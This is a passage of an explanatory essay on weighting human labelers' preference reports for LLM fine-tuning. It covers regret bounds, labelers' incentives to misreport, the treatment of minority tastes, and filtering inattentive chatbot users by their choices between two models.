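The proof tracks the total weight of all the labelers. Large errors make the total fall quickly, but it can never fall below the best labeler's weight, so the system can't keep relying on labelers who do much worse. A larger α reduces the weight of poor labelers sooner, but good labelers also lose more weight when they are unlucky. The best compromise is α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), which limits regret to 3√(T ln N / 2). Regret per round therefore approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows.

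This guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With five labelers and 20 rounds, it allows a regret of 0.60 per round, although always reporting 0.5 would give a squared error of only 0.25. The bound falls to 0.05 after about 2,900 rounds, or more than 55 years of weekly updates. Actual regret can be much lower than the bound, as in the example.

The best single labeler can also be a low standard. If a hundred labelers each report random numbers between 0 and 1, each has an expected squared error of 0.33. Their average stays close to 0.5, which gives an error of about 0.25, so equal weights do better than any of them. With equal weights, regret grows in proportion to T only when labelers' errors don't cancel out, as in the example with four uninformed labelers.

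### Simulations and radio data

Hao and Duan tested the rule in 2024 on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, but they generated the labelers' preferences and the correct answers at random. In a run with five labelers and 100 rounds, more accurate labelers ended up with more weight. With 100 labelers, regret per round approached zero under the rule but not under equal weights or the median. These results concern the weights, not the quality of the summaries.

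Their 2026 extension, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, moves to questions with a factual answer, such as whether a road is congested. In a simulation with five workers whose reports ranged from nearly right to mostly wrong, the best worker had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds.

The paper's only real dataset contains about 500,000 WiFi transmissions. The "workers" were radio users whose measurements gave a probability that each of four channels was busy. The researchers used the weighted reports to train GPT-2 to answer "busy" or "idle". Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions. The rule had the highest win rate of the six methods they compared, and the median came second. A win is a question that the trained model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong, so the win rate doesn't reflect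 any new mistakes that training causes.

Hedge did badly in these tests, which the 2026 paper attributes to misreporting. But the paper also reports a simulation with 50 workers, 20 questions per round and the same step size for both methods. Over 500 rounds under those conditions, a worker whose true belief is 0.7 would gain most by reporting 0.7004. If misreporting caused Hedge to fail there, the simulated workers must have exaggerated far more than was in their own interest.

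### Faulty checks and newcomers

The system may sometimes record the wrong outcome, for instance because a traffic sensor fails. If this happens with probability ε, a labeler whose belief is b does best by reporting (1 − 2ε)b + ε. With 10% of outcomes wrong, a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.66, and a belief of 0.99 becomes 0.89. The 2026 paper proves that regret per round rises by at most 2ε, assuming that errors occur independently from one question to the next. But if customers consistently reward longer answers, labelers will learn to predict that bias instead.

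Accurate newcomers can catch up, but slowly. Suppose a new labeler starts with a tenth of an established labeler's weight and has an expected squared error 0.1 lower. With five labelers and a step size set for 500 rounds, the proven limit on how long the new labeler takes to overtake the established one is about 430 rounds.

The developer also has to set newcomers' starting weights carefully. Because weights only fall, a careful labeler with an expected squared error of 0.21 would have a weight of about 0.0035 after 500 rounds. A labeler with a poor record who could register again with a weight of 1 would then have more than 280 times as much influence as the careful labeler.

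### Asking one labeler per round

Collecting every labeler's answer in each round is expensive, so the 2026 paper also considers a system that queries only one labeler per round. It picks labelers with probability proportional to their weights and updates only the chosen labeler's weight. Each weight combines a fixed minimum, β, with a score that falls when the labeler makes errors. The minimum ensures that everyone still gets picked occasionally.

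The paper says that regret still grows only with √T, but its proof contains a mistake. One step needs β to be at least ½, while the proof assumes that it is at most ½. This matters when even the best labeler is sometimes wrong, because every labeler's score then eventually shrinks to almost nothing. They all end up with nearly the same minimum weight, and the system picks almost at random.

The paper's simulation didn't reveal this problem because its best worker was nearly always right. After 2,500 rounds, that worker had an almost 80% chance of being picked. If the worker's expected squared error had been 0.21, the same formulas would have given a chance of about 35%. With that error in a game of 25,000 rounds, the chance would have been 21%, barely more than the 20% chance under random choice among five workers.

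Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solve a closely related problem with lotteries. Before each choice, their method goes back over every past round, draws one forecaster for each, and gives that forecaster a penalty point with a probability that rises with the forecaster's error in that round. It then picks the forecaster with the fewest points. When only one forecaster reports per round, regret grows roughly with T^(2/3), and they believe no truthful method can improve on this. When everyone reports, regret grows roughly with √(TN). For 100 forecasters, √N is 10, compared with about 2.1 for the √(ln N) in Hao and Duan's bound.

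### What labelers want weight for

Komiyama and colleagues accept that drawback because their forecasters want to be picked, whereas Hao and Duan's labelers want a large weight regardless of how much others have. In a weighted average, though, a labeler's influence depends on her share of the total weight. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights, Ann believes 0.7, and she knows that Ben will report 0.9. If α is 0.4, Ann maximizes her expected share after the round by reporting about 0.67. Moving away from Ben's report lowers her share a little when he is right and raises it more when he is wrong. If α is 0.05, she would report about 0.695, so the incentive to misreport is slight at the small step sizes that suit long games.

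Labelers' desire for weight also explains why Hao and Duan reject the median, which is strategyproof for labelers who care about the result on a single scale. In their 2024 game, a labeler gets weight only by being the median. If everyone else reports 0.2, reporting anything different gains a labeler no weight, so everyone may settle on 0.2 whatever they believe. The 2026 paper separately objects that the median can fail even with honest labelers. If most labelers are usually wrong, the median is too, however often one labeler has been right, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

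Hao and Duan say that labelers want weight so they can pull the model toward their own preferences. But such a labeler could earn weight by reporting honestly and then use it to lie about a few pairs. Suppose each round has 20 pairs and α is 0.05. A labeler who thinks the first response in one pair has a 0.7 probability of being preferred, but reports 0, loses only about 0.12% of their expected weight. If they already hold 90% of the total weight, that lie can reverse the label. The proof of honesty doesn't cover this case because it assumes labelers value only the weight itself.

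There is some evidence that workers lie to get better work. The 2026 paper cites studies in which many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave false answers to screening questions, such as which devices they owned, to qualify for higher-paying tasks. These workers lied about themselves, not about the items they judged. The paper's other example is weaker. Some weather forecasters report a 5% chance of rain as 25%. The paper attributes this to a desire for influence, but Roughgarden and Schrijvers say forecasters do it because people dislike being surprised by rain.

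### When no outcome can settle the question

Traffic reports suit this method well because they can be checked afterward. California has nearly 40,000 sensors in its roads, and their data arrive too late to replace drivers' reports but in time to score them. The 2026 paper says that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack such checks.

For matters of taste, the closest thing to an outcome is what customers turn out to prefer. Hao and Duan's 2024 model uses customers' preferences as the outcome and treats a labeler's preference as a forecast of them. In the college-aid example, 80% of customers prefer other content to information about Pell Grants. Suppose a low-income labeler reports a 90% preference for the grant information, a high-income labeler reports 10%, and a randomly chosen customer decides each outcome. The expected squared error is 0.65 for the low-income labeler and 0.17 for the high-income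 labeler. With α at 0.05, the low-income labeler's expected weight falls to about 9% of the high-income labeler's after 100 rounds.

The low-income labeler can avoid this by reporting 20%, the share of customers who want the grant information. But then the report contains no information about what low-income students need. If every labeler does the same, the system learns that other content wins 80% of comparisons, which it could have learned by training on the customers' own pooled votes.

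Scoring labelers can still correct for an unrepresentative group of them if the customers who decide the outcomes represent everyone the model serves. It also makes sense when labelers supply evidence about a fact, one of the three roles Coyne distinguishes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that developers have to decide, among other things, whether to remove labelers who give too many unexpected answers, and that companies often leave their reasons for such choices partly or entirely unstated.

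Methods that estimate reliability without checking outcomes put even more pressure on labelers with minority views, because they infer the right answer from the labelers' own choices. Suppose such a method assumes that each of five labelers is right 80% of the time, and four of them choose response A. The method gives the fifth labeler's answer a 99.9% chance of being right if it is A, but a 1.5% chance if it is B. The 2026 paper proves that labelers can increase their weight under these methods by copying the majority.

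*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each labeler is and gives less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable labelers disagree. This may help when the disagreement comes from mistakes, but when labelers differ in taste, it gives the least weight to the comparisons where their preferences conflict.

### Rating users by their choices between two models

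Chatbot companies can also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to a question and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted to find out but have no particular reason to choose carefully. The company can't easily check their choices with gold questions or repeats, because users write their own prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, and a particular user takes care on a share η of comparisons and guesses on the rest, then

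$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}+\eta\,\big(\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

If μ is 0.8, a user who is always careful picks the stronger model 80% of the time, and one who is careful half the time picks it 65% of the time.

The method estimates attentiveness with an expectation-maximization algorithm:

1. Guess how attentiveness varies across users, for example that 80% are careful and 20% mostly guess.
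2. Use each user's choices to calculate how likely that user is to have each level of attentiveness.
3. Revise the guess about the whole population to fit those results, and repeat until it stops changing.
4. Keep the labels of the most attentive users and train on those.

Suppose μ is 0.74, and the algorithm estimates that 80% of users are careful, with an η of 0.98, and the other 20% have an η of 0.2. A user who picked the stronger model in 35 of 50 comparisons is then 97% likely to be careful, but one who picked it in 30 is only 38% likely to be. Cai and Li prove that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and comparisons grow, if μ is known and the same for everyone.

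They tested the filter on 400 simulated users, mostly with 50 comparisons each. A reward model stood in for a careful user's judgment, and the researchers then trained a language model with DPO on either everyone's labels or those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Across eight combinations of language model, dataset and user population, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 8 percentage points. The benefit depended on having two models of different quality:

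| How often the stronger model won | Win rate with all users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

A reward model also judged the wins, so the experiment rewarded agreement with the kind of judgment used to define a careful user. The results don't show how the filter would treat real people with different tastes.

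Cai and Li note that a fully careful user with μ at 0.6 makes the same choices, on average, as a user with μ at 1 who takes care only a fifth of the time. To tell such users apart, they suggest using prior knowledge about μ to rule out one explanation, grouping users by the topics they ask about, or estimating each user's μ with a reward model. But people who ask about the same topic can still want different answers, and a pooled reward model would mostly predict the majority's preferences.

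Suppose the stronger model writes longer answers, and a user who likes short ones carefully picks the weaker model in 30 of 50 comparisons. With the earlier numbers, the method gives this user about a 0.02% chance of being careful, compared with 1% for someone who picked each model 25 times. Yet a user who picks the weaker model much more than half the time is clearly not guessing. A developer could treat a strong lean toward either model as a sign of attention, but careful users whose tastes divide their choices evenly would still look like guessers.

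Cai and Li also suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. Users who learned how the company measured attention could earn these rewards by working out which answer came from the stronger model and choosing it, even when they preferred the other.
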